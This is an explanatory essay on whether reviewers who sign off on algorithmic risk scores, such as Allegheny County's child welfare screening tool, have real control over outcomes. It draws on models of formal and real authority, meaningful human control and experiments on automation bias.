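# Who controls the outcome when a person signs off on an algorithm's score or recommendation

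## Recommendation and scoring systems and the person who signs off

A scoring system is software that assigns a person or case a number or category to guide a decision. Suppose a caseworker in a child welfare office opens a new report about a family. She types in the names, and the screen shows a rating of "high" and a recommendation to send an investigator. The notes from the phone call contain little detail. She clicks "accept", and the file records her as the person who made the decision.

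Risk scores of this kind have spread widely through government (Wildeman 2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*), but researchers know little about how officials use them day to day. Police officers use them when deciding whether to charge or release a suspect, and job centres have used them to decide how much help an unemployed person gets.

In the invented case, the caseworker is the reviewer, the person who formally accepts or rejects the system's output in a single case. Her agency is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work, and the company or university team that built the software is the vendor. The software has a cut-off, the score at which a case moves from one category or treatment to another. If the caseworker had decided not to send an investigator, that would have been an override, a decision that departs from the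 output.

### How a score comes about

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, is a useful example because it has published unusually detailed documents about its system. Since August 2016, its child welfare office has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate a report of suspected abuse or neglect or to "screen it out". The details below come mostly from the county Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), and the figures are from the tool's early years.

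Someone first has to choose what the tool will predict. The county wanted to know which children were in danger, but no database records that directly. The researchers therefore chose two events that are recorded. For families who were investigated, the tool predicted whether a judge would place the child in care within two years of the investigation. For the others, it predicted whether someone would report the family again within two years. The researchers wanted outcomes that were not too rare and did not simply reflect the agency's own habits. They considered placement reasonably independent of the agency because a judge orders it after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. The second version of the tool, which replaced the first in late 2018, dropped the repeat report and kept placement.

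The score predicts placement, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Harm and placement are different events, since a child can suffer harm that nobody reports. The research team checked the placement score against hospital records. Of the children with the top score of 20, 0.65 percent had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 percent of those with a score of 1. That is decent evidence that the score tracks at least one kind of harm, but it is still a forecast of what a judge will do rather than a measurement of danger.

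Stand-ins like this are normal. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a prediction target. (A standard example from healthcare is predicting the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needs.) Most interviewees made do with the data they already had. They compromised more readily on whether the target captured the right concept than on whether a model could predict it. One used a fixed minimum predictive accuracy to decide whether to continue a project, and another gave up a richer target because the code was a nuisance to maintain. In practice, the vendor's or the deployer's data scientists do much of this choosing long before any reviewer sees a case.

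Allegheny's tool draws on 21 administrative sources, including child protection files, publicly funded mental health and addiction services, and county jail bookings. Old reports about a family, even unsubstantiated ones, count until they are removed from the files under state rules. The county left out race because including it did not improve accuracy, but acknowledged that other factors, such as criminal justice history, correlate with race. If the records hold nothing on anyone in the report beyond basics such as age and address, the software produces no score. This happened with about one report in ten in April 2017.

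A model then turns the data into a number. The first version used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each factor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is one of more than a hundred facts about the child or the household, and each b is a weight the researchers estimated from past cases. The software then expressed the risk as a score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the researchers compared four methods for the second version: ordinary logistic regression, a variant called LASSO that discards weak factors, and random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees.

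At launch, the placement model had an accuracy of 70 percent, measured by the area under the curve. This means that, given one child whom a judge later placed in care and one whom no judge did, the model assigns the first child the higher risk about 70 times in 100. Chance alone would do so 50 times, so the model is useful for ranking families but still ranks many pairs wrongly.

Technical choices in building a scoring system can rule out some outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed someone who had built an essay marker with a six-point scale and tuned it to the most popular accuracy measure in the literature. The model that did best on that measure never awarded a six, and some students rewrote their essays dozens of times trying to get one.

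Some scoring systems don't learn from old records. In Ohio, according to Ohio SACWIS's *Risk Scores (family assessment) screen*, a guide for users of the state's case-management software, the caseworker answers a fixed list of questions about the family. The software then calculates one score for abuse and one for neglect, and the higher of the two sets the risk level. Because the caseworker supplies the data, she has an influence over the score that the reviewer in Pittsburgh lacks, though she doesn't choose the questions or the points.

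The cut-off determines the default response to a score. If a county lowered its cut-off from 18 to 17, every family with a score of 17 would get a different default, although nothing about those families had changed. Allegheny County flags the highest scores as "mandatory screen-ins", a term the county itself puts in quotation marks because a supervisor may still decline to investigate. The county wanted its cut-off to catch as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury. Setting a cut-off is more a policy decision than a statistical one, since it depends on how many needless investigations one will accept to miss fewer dangerous cases. The deployer's managers usually make that decision, sometimes together with professionals in the field. In a hospital, for instance, data scientists may choose the cut-off with clinicians.

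In Allegheny, the call screener takes a report by phone, enters the details and clicks to generate a score. She and her supervisor must have the score before they can finalise a decision. They see one number for the whole report, the highest score of any child in it, on a picture of a thermometer. Staff can flag a score that looks wrong, but they cannot change it. The county set the rules for this display and hired others to build the system, paying Auckland University of Technology $500,000 for the method and model and the consultancy Deloitte $280,000 for technology.

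A person signs off only after the algorithm has produced its score. In Allegheny County, the call screener recommends whether to investigate and the supervisor decides. A score above the cut-off makes investigation the default action, though the supervisor can decide against it, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Supervisors followed that default in 61 percent of flagged reports between December 2016 and November 2018. The county documents and reviews the overrides. In Ohio, the calculated risk level appears as view-only text. To override it, a worker selects "yes", ticks a reason and writes a narrative, according to Ohio SACWIS's *Policy Override (family assessment) screen*. The worker can change the level only to "intensive", and nobody can edit the screen after the assessment is approved.

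The last stage is an appeal, if there is one, in which the affected person asks a court, a senior official or a complaints body to review the decision. That requires some knowledge of how the decision was made, which is why the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), wants deployers to explain their automated decisions well enough for people to challenge them. Allegheny, by contrast, withheld its score from both investigators and the courts, at least as of 2019. There is a good reason for this policy, since an investigator who has seen a score of 20 may visit a family expecting the worst. But it also means that a judge who rules on a placement cannot examine the score that helped to open the case.

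### Recommenders

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a user. Engineers at the platform choose something to predict, for instance whether a user will click on a video or how long she will watch it. They train a model on records of what people did before, then use it to score each candidate item.

A child welfare tool compares one case with a cut-off, while a recommender compares many items with each other and displays the few at the top, so an item's rank matters more than its score. No official signs off on the result. The user picks from the items she sees, and her click counts as the decision. The click is usually also added to the data the model learns from. She seldom has anything to appeal, because she nominally got what she chose.

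The stakes of a single choice are usually low. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, gives song suggestions and the fastest route to work as examples of small decisions that people hand to software without harm. (A scoring system can also put a "recommendation" on the screen, such as "investigate". That concerns one case, and a reviewer has to answer it.)

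### Three ways to involve a person

Organisations usually divide the work between system and person in one of three ways. The system may decide alone (human "out of the loop"), a person may approve each output before it takes effect ("in the loop"), or the system may act by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong ("on the loop"), as a safety driver does in a self-driving test car. *Automated decision-making* (2022) uses these customary labels in its conceptual analysis of the three.

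People use these labels loosely. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the phrase to any AI system whose operation includes human feedback or intervention, which would cover much more than case-by-case approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a human "over the loop", who sets the objectives and looks at overall performance without reviewing individual cases. Monitoring also varies in strength. Where there are too many decisions to check, staff may review only a sample, and the EDPS warns that they then find errors after the decisions have taken effect, while people outside the sample get no review.

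Some deployers mix the arrangements according to the stakes. *AllotNet* (2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid, may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone on its own, so that rejected applicants have a person they can ask why.

That wish for someone answerable is one reason organisations and lawmakers prefer to have a person approve important decisions. Another is that a model works only with the facts in its records, which don't include the hesitation in a caller's voice or a mother's move out of a violent home last week. Barot adds that some decisions depend on ethical and social considerations that a calculation of likelihoods leaves out. A reviewer might also catch plain mistakes, such as a file that mixes up two people with the same name. European data protection law therefore restricts decisions based only on automated processing if they significantly affect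 someone, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Organisations also have their own reasons to have a person approve the software's output. Doing so keeps much of the software's speed and lets them describe it as support for staff, as Allegheny has always described its tool. They can also use that description as a defence. According to *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a sharply critical Defector article, New York City's child welfare agency holds that its algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for employees and make no final decisions.

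All of this depends on the reviewer being able to do what her role requires. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and objected that they assume this ability. The caseworker in the invented case is officially the decision-maker and has the right to click "reject". But before the call came in, other people had chosen what the software predicts, which records it reads and which scores count as "high". She may have effective control, roughly the power to change outcomes in the direction she intends, or those earlier choices may have already decided the family's case.

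## Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the recognised right to take a decision, such as a caseworker's right to click "reject" on an algorithm's recommendation. Effective control is the power to change outcomes in an intended direction, with the knowledge and practical freedom to use it. A caseworker may have formal authority but know too little to use it well. A manager who sets the score cut-off doesn't decide any individual family's case, but she changes the outcomes of many cases in the direction she wants.

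Causal influence is weaker than control because it includes any difference a person makes to an outcome. A clerk who mistypes a date of birth may change a family's score without meaning to or finding out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, mention an operator whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. Nothing happens unless he presses it, but he has too little information and too few options to control the outcome.

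Responsibility is a separate matter, and the word has several senses. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) separates role responsibility (the duties that go with a job) from causal responsibility (a person's actual contribution to the outcome), and both from legal and moral responsibility. The caseworker has role responsibility from her first day at work, but moral responsibility, according to *Don't blame me* (2026), typically requires that a person's actions caused the outcome and that she understood the situation well enough. In that study's drone-crash experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. Their feelings don't establish who was responsible, but they suggest that people notice when they have no meaningful choice.

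An organisation can therefore give someone a duty without the power to carry it out. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that this creates an illusion of human control. Nominal oversight is a common name for human review in which the reviewer has formal authority but little effective control.

### Aghion and Tirole's model

Economists studied the same split inside companies long before scoring systems became common. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model this split mathematically and call effective control over decisions "real authority".

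In the model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an adviser makes proposals. All the projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that neither party would pick one without knowing more. Both put effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and each learns either everything or nothing. The principal succeeds with probability E and the adviser with probability e.

If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, whatever the adviser wants. If only the adviser is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The probabilities are:

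- the principal decides on her own knowledge: E
- the adviser's proposal prevails: (1 − E)e
- nobody knows enough to choose: (1 − E)(1 − e)

The principal could legally overrule the adviser even when she knows nothing, but it would be unwise.

The reviewer corresponds to the principal, and the scoring system to the adviser. Suppose a supervisor has time to look properly into one report in five (E = 0.2), and the system gives a recommendation in nine out of ten (e = 0.9). If she signs 1,000 reports, she decides 200 of them on her own knowledge. The system's recommendation prevails in another 720 (0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the total), and the remaining 80 get neither a proper look nor a recommendation.

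How much this matters depends on congruence, which Aghion and Tirole write as α. In the simplest version of their model, α is the probability that both parties prefer the same project. If α is 0.9, the supervisor would have decided 72 of those 720 reports differently had she looked into them. Of the 200 reports she did examine, 180 had a recommendation, and she disagrees with a tenth of those. She therefore overrides only 18 of the system's 900 recommendations, or 2 percent.

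She could look into more reports, of course. The model explains why she may not want to. Her expected payoff is

u = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is what the right decision is worth to her and g(E) is the cost of her effort. Without her own information she can expect eαB, and with it she gets B, so becoming informed is worth (1 − αe)B. In the example that comes to 0.19B. If the system agreed with her only half the time, it would be 0.55B, almost three times as much. A better system gives her less reason to check it, and this is true of a perfectly rational reviewer with no bias at all.

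Aghion and Tirole also show that a principal with more subordinates learns less about each one's work, and that she investigates less when a decision is urgent. People who oversee software face the same constraints. In a study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, people with expertise in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI model's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

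The analogy between adviser and software fails in several places. The adviser in the model has interests, such as his career or an easier workload. He works harder to be informed the less often his boss interferes, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm benefits from overloading its managers somewhat so that their subordinates show initiative. Software has no interests and computes the same score whether or not anyone accepts it, so overloading a reviewer brings no such benefit. The software's owners do have interests. A vendor wants the deployer to renew the contract, and the deployer may want fewer investigations or decisions it can defend in the newspapers. Congruence then means how well the reviewer's aims fit those of the organisations that built and bought the system.

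An uninformed adviser in the model also admits his ignorance, while a scoring system may produce a number from a file that contains very little information. The principal hires the adviser and chooses how much authority to delegate. The caseworker did neither, and her agency could take the decision away from her at any time. In that respect the deployer fits the role of principal better, with the caseworker and the software both below it. I think the main result still holds despite these differences, because rubber-stamping requires only a decision-maker who hasn't examined the case and a recommendation that is usually acceptable.

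### What an override rate leaves out

Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often principals overrule their advisers as one way to measure real authority. They add that the count needs correcting because an adviser who expects a refusal may not make the proposal. Software developers could similarly keep adjusting a system towards what reviewers accept, and overrides would then fall because the reviewers are getting their way.

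A bigger problem is that an override can be right or wrong. Take 1,000 yes-or-no cases in which the system makes 50 errors. One reviewer overrides 40 outputs, all of them errors, and leaves 10 wrong decisions. Another overrides 40 outputs at random. Since 5 percent of outputs are wrong, she can expect to correct two errors and reverse 38 correct outputs, which would leave 50 − 2 + 38 = 86 wrong decisions.

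| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only errors | 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Overrides at random | 40 | about 2 | about 38 | about 86 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The first two reviewers both override 4 percent of cases. The one who picks at random has causal influence, since she changes 40 people's outcomes, but she doesn't change them in the direction she intends. Those 40 people would be better off if she accepted everything.

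An override rate of zero is just as ambiguous. Suppose a system makes no errors in a month's cases. One reviewer studies every file, agrees with every output and would have rejected a wrong one. Her colleague clicks "accept" without reading. Their records are identical, though only the first has effective control. Their employer could tell them apart by slipping in some files with known errors and checking whether each reviewer rejects them.

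The Allegheny supervisors overrode the default in 39 percent of flagged reports, which is good evidence that they could decline an investigation and were willing to. The rate doesn't show whether they declined the right ones.

### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a more careful measure of a person's causal responsibility. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

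H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A decision that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of one bit, and a foregone conclusion has none. Let X be the reviewer's decision and Y the system's output. For yes-or-no decisions, the reviewer's share is

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about her decision once the output is known. If the output completely determines what she does, her share is 0. If her decisions are independent of it, her share is 1.

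The measure captures how much of a decision comes from the person, regardless of how good the decision is. Suppose the system recommends yes in half the cases, and reviewers override its yeses and noes equally often. The reviewer in the table who overrides only errors and the one who overrides at random then both have a share of about 0.24. A reviewer who ignored the system and tossed a coin would score 1. A reviewer who did the opposite of every recommendation would score 0, because anyone who knew the system's output could predict her decision.

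To predict how large the share should be, Douer and Meyer assume that people combine the system's output with their own evidence in the best possible way. Without any help, a reviewer should say "danger" if her evidence is at least β times as likely when there is danger as when there isn't:

β = (1 − p)/p × (what is at stake if there is no danger) / (what is at stake if there is)

Here p is the probability of danger before she looks. If the stakes are equal and one case in ten is dangerous, β is 9. An alarm from the system might raise p to 0.5, which lowers β to 1, while silence might lower p to 0.02, which raises β to 49. A sensible reviewer with a good system will seldom have evidence strong enough to go against it.

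Douer and Meyer tested these predictions in two laboratory experiments, in which participants classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predicted shares correlated strongly with the shares people took on and with how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it less than they should have and so took on too much responsibility. Douer and Meyer conclude that when a system is far more capable than its user, the user's causal share will be small even if she formally has a major role.

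These results seriously challenge the assumption that a person placed in the loop contributes to the outcome. But they come from simple laboratory tasks, and the 2018 model assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of how good the person and the system are. Douer and Meyer also propose using the measure to gauge meaningful human control, because they assume such control requires some causal responsibility. A reviewer who studies every file and rightly agrees with the system each time is a problem for this proposal, because her share of causal responsibility is zero under the measure.

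### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

That reviewer differs from her careless colleague in what she would have done with a wrong output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of control on such conditionals.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and it still has no universally accepted definition. The word "meaningful" reflects a general worry, described in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, that merely involving a person doesn't make her effective, especially if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

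Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires a decision-making system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They adapt this condition from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory that knowing something requires that you would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

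A model can have a good record on past cases while relying on the wrong feature. For example, an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies got its new pictures right, but it relied on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he decided to drink. With complex technology, responsibility may trace back to someone else. A pilot should check before take-off that the cockpit systems will let him do his duty. If he does and a hidden fault still causes an accident, the designers or the people who maintained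 the aircraft may be responsible.

A reviewer may be allowed to override a score but unable to see what went into it. For example, a family might have a score of 19, mostly because a neighbour with a grudge made three false reports years ago. The caseworker would reject the score if she knew this, but she doesn't, so she accepts it. She would have done the same if the reports had been true, so her decision doesn't depend on whether they were, even though that is the fact that matters.

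Yet the arrangement as a whole might pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to belong to designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator. If the county's managers knew that old reports are sometimes false and decided to count them anyway, the system's behavior reflects their reasons, and one can trace the result to them. Human control over the family's case then lies with the managers rather than the caseworker. I think this is an advantage of the account, since it leaves open who in the chain has control.

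It also leaves open whose reasons should count, which its authors accept is a moral question on which people will disagree. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later refinement by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to the action, from distal ones, which are further away. "Send an investigator today" is a proximal reason and "keep children safe" is a distal one. A system can follow the first perfectly and still fail to keep children safe. The conditions are also hard to apply. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs to meet them. Meeting them doesn't make a system good, since people can be in full control of something harmful.

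### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask about the individual overseer. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective if and only if she has:

- **causal power**: she can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world
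- **epistemic access**: she has sufficient knowledge of her decision situation
- **self-control**: she can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it
- **fitting intentions**: her intentions suit her role

A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option" and gives the person overseeing the system no causal power. Someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving cars may have a working button but still lose self-control because the job is so dull that her mind wanders. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the context. The first three together amount to moral responsibility and the fourth is fitting intentions, so the researchers summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

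The caseworker who can't see the neighbour's old reports has causal power, since her override would take effect. She is also alert and means well, but she lacks epistemic access. On this account, she is therefore neither an effective overseer of that score nor morally responsible for the mistake, even though her name is on the file. She would be both if she had learned about the grudge during the phone call. Sterz and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do includes understanding a system's output but doesn't mention its input.

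It is harder for Sterz and colleagues to account for a caseworker who sees that the score is wrong but whose manager reprimands staff who override. The override button works, and they count an unattractive option as a real one. She knows what to do and is physically and mentally able to do it. The only condition she could fail is fitting intentions, so they would have to treat the manager's pressure as a defect in her motives. They do recognize causes of this kind, including role conflicts, time pressure and the fear of having to justify an override, but "practical freedom" better describes what she lacks.

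A person can have effective control over a decision without providing effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour. He has effective control over the outcome, but they call his oversight ineffective because his intentions don't fit the role.

### The assumption of a final human decision-maker

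When an organisation says that a person makes the final decision, it usually means to suggest that she determines the outcome. For that to be true, four premises have to hold:

1. The reviewer can change the outcome.
2. She can tell when she should.
3. She will do so when it is warranted.
4. The outcome depends mainly on decisions about single cases.

The first premise is about causal power, the second about epistemic access, and the third about self-control, intentions and the freedom to act on them. All three must hold at once, and modest failures add up. Suppose a system makes 50 errors and every override takes effect. If the reviewer recognises 60 percent of the errors (30) and acts on 70 percent of those, she corrects 21, and 29 people still get the wrong decision. How many errors reviewers notice and act on is an empirical question, which experiments on deference to automated advice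 can help answer.

The fourth premise matches none of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, because it concerns choices that other people make before any case arrives. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches results across many cases and may retrain or redesign the system. A reviewer normally does only real-time oversight. If a county lowers its cut-off and the system flags 100 more families, none of those flags is an error, because the system is doing what the county asked. A reviewer with excellent judgement and complete freedom could check all 100 files for mistakes and find nothing to override.

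## Automation bias in people who review scores

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she acts on a wrong output, for example by sending an investigator to a family whose file the software has mixed up with another. She makes an error of omission if she misses a problem that the system didn't flag, such as a dangerous home with a low score. If reviewers make these errors often, requiring their signature does little to protect against the system's mistakes.

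### The flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported the classic experiment on both errors. Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red.

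Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
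| Events missed, of the 6 the aid overlooked | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students knew that the instruments contradicting the aid were perfect, but only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed every one. They didn't think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, below the actual 94 percent.

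Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 events where the aid failed. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would stop improving overall results once it failed on about one event in five. A system can therefore cause a lot of automation bias and still improve results on average, while making them worse for the people whose cases it gets wrong.

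### Complacency, justified trust and default acceptance

Complacency means watching a system too little because it usually works. It overlaps with automation bias, and researchers don't always distinguish the two in the same way. Skitka counted a missed event as automation bias if the aid had failed to announce it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues attribute errors to automation bias when the aid gives wrong advice and to complacency when it gives none.

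A reviewer may fail to look at the evidence, or may look at it and give it too little weight. If a supervisor never opens the file, giving her more time might help. Another supervisor might read in the file that the doctor found nothing wrong and still send an investigator because the score is 19. More time is less likely to help her, because she already has the information she needs.

A reviewer is justified in trusting a system if she has good evidence that it is right more often than she is in the kind of case she is reviewing. The students had good reason to rely on the aid for ordinary events, since it raised their scores, but not when a gauge they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

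A high acceptance rate can't establish automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with software, describes a better measure from a review by Goddard and colleagues. Researchers record a person's judgement, show her the system's output, and count how often she replaces a correct judgement with a wrong one. This excludes mistakes people would have made anyway. But the measure works only if people form a judgement before they see the output, which doesn't happen in many offices.

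Default acceptance occurs when a reviewer accepts an output because doing so is the easiest, fastest or safest course, whatever she believes. A caseworker who thinks a score is wrong but accepts it to avoid an argument with her manager doesn't have automation bias. One could separate default acceptance from automation bias by making it as easy, fast and safe to disagree as to agree. If reviewers still tended to follow wrong outputs, the cause would be their judgement.

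Automation bias and default acceptance mix in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort, which is default acceptance, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI, which looks more like automation bias.

### Why monitoring is hard for people

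Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined the two ideas in a model based on attention. People have limited attention, so when a manual task competes with an automated one, they attend to the manual task and leave the automated one unmonitored. This works well most of the time, so they have little reason to stop. In the flight experiment, the joystick needed constant attention, unlike the gauges.

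Competition between tasks can't fully explain automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because some outputs are hard to verify. The evidence on time pressure is also mixed.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why monitoring is a bad job to leave to people. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate as much as they can, then leave the operator to do the remaining tasks and check that the automation is working. According to research she cites, even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

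In a recent Volvo Cars experiment mentioned in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

Bainbridge's other argument applies more directly to scores. Organisations often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet the operator must then judge whether those decisions are good. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can check only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A supervisor who sees a single number built from more than a hundred facts is in a similar position.

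Skill is another problem, because people keep their knowledge of a process by using it and finding out whether they were right. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. A child welfare office could have the same problem once the people who screened calls without a score retire.

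The comparison with a control room has limits. A supervisor who reviews reports has to decide each case rather than watch a steady dial. She also has information that the software lacks, such as what the caller said, which gives her a better chance of catching an error than someone who can see only the machine.

### Experiments with scores and advice

In 2019, Green and Chen tested people's use of criminal risk scores by giving participants a pretrial case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

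*Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024) reports that participants also couldn't tell how well they or the algorithm were doing. This is a serious problem for human review because a reviewer needs some idea of whether she or the algorithm is more likely to be right to disagree sensibly.

People can also use algorithmic advice too little. In another laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the advice. Barot describes a study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts, even when the human error rate was up to twice as high. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

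Automation bias also affects professionals. Jacobs and colleagues asked clinicians to choose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, with or without a recommendation from a machine learning system. Barot reports that the two groups did about equally well overall, and that both did worse than the system alone. But when the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who had none, so similar overall results can hide harm in the cases that review is supposed to catch.

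In another of Barot's examples, Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a person. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower if they thought it came from an AI system, but the quality of the advice affected their diagnoses whatever its label. The doctors may have been anchored by the first answer they saw, which raises the question of whether "automation bias" is the right name.

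Sele and Chugunova did find a difference between the two sources. In their experiment, described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, 292 students at ETH, a technical university, predicted how other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or a person. The researchers chose almost identical estimates and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

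Participants chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They adjusted the algorithm's estimates less often than nearly identical estimates from humans, which fits automation bias.

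Most worryingly, participants were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust, they made smaller changes to the estimates with large errors. This was true of both sources. People who don't know the answer can't tell how far off an estimate is, so a bad one may look as plausible as a good one. Even so, having this human check made people more willing to use the algorithm.

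Later studies suggest that the size of the bias depends heavily on the participants and their tasks. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the subject and had good reason to finish quickly. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

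*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on identifying aircraft with a decision aid. The rates of following wrong advice were 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other, far below the two-thirds in the flight experiment. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that a rate from one setting shouldn't be assumed to hold in another.

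### Selective adherence

A reviewer may follow the same system's advice more readily about some people than about others. Public administration researchers Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for cases where an official follows algorithmic advice because it fits a stereotype about a group. Unlike automation bias, this doesn't require much trust in the software, because the official was already inclined to act that way and the score gives her a respectable reason to do so.

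An overall acceptance rate can hide differences in how reviewers treat groups. Suppose a system flags 100 families from each of two groups, and the flags are equally accurate for both. If supervisors accept 90 flags for one group and 70 for the other, their overall acceptance rate is 80 percent, but their decisions send investigators to 20 more families in the first group.

Barot reports that participants in Green's experiments were biased against certain profiles and so amplified the bias in the algorithm's score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Green and Chen's study, the score reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants but affected high-risk defendants of different races unequally.

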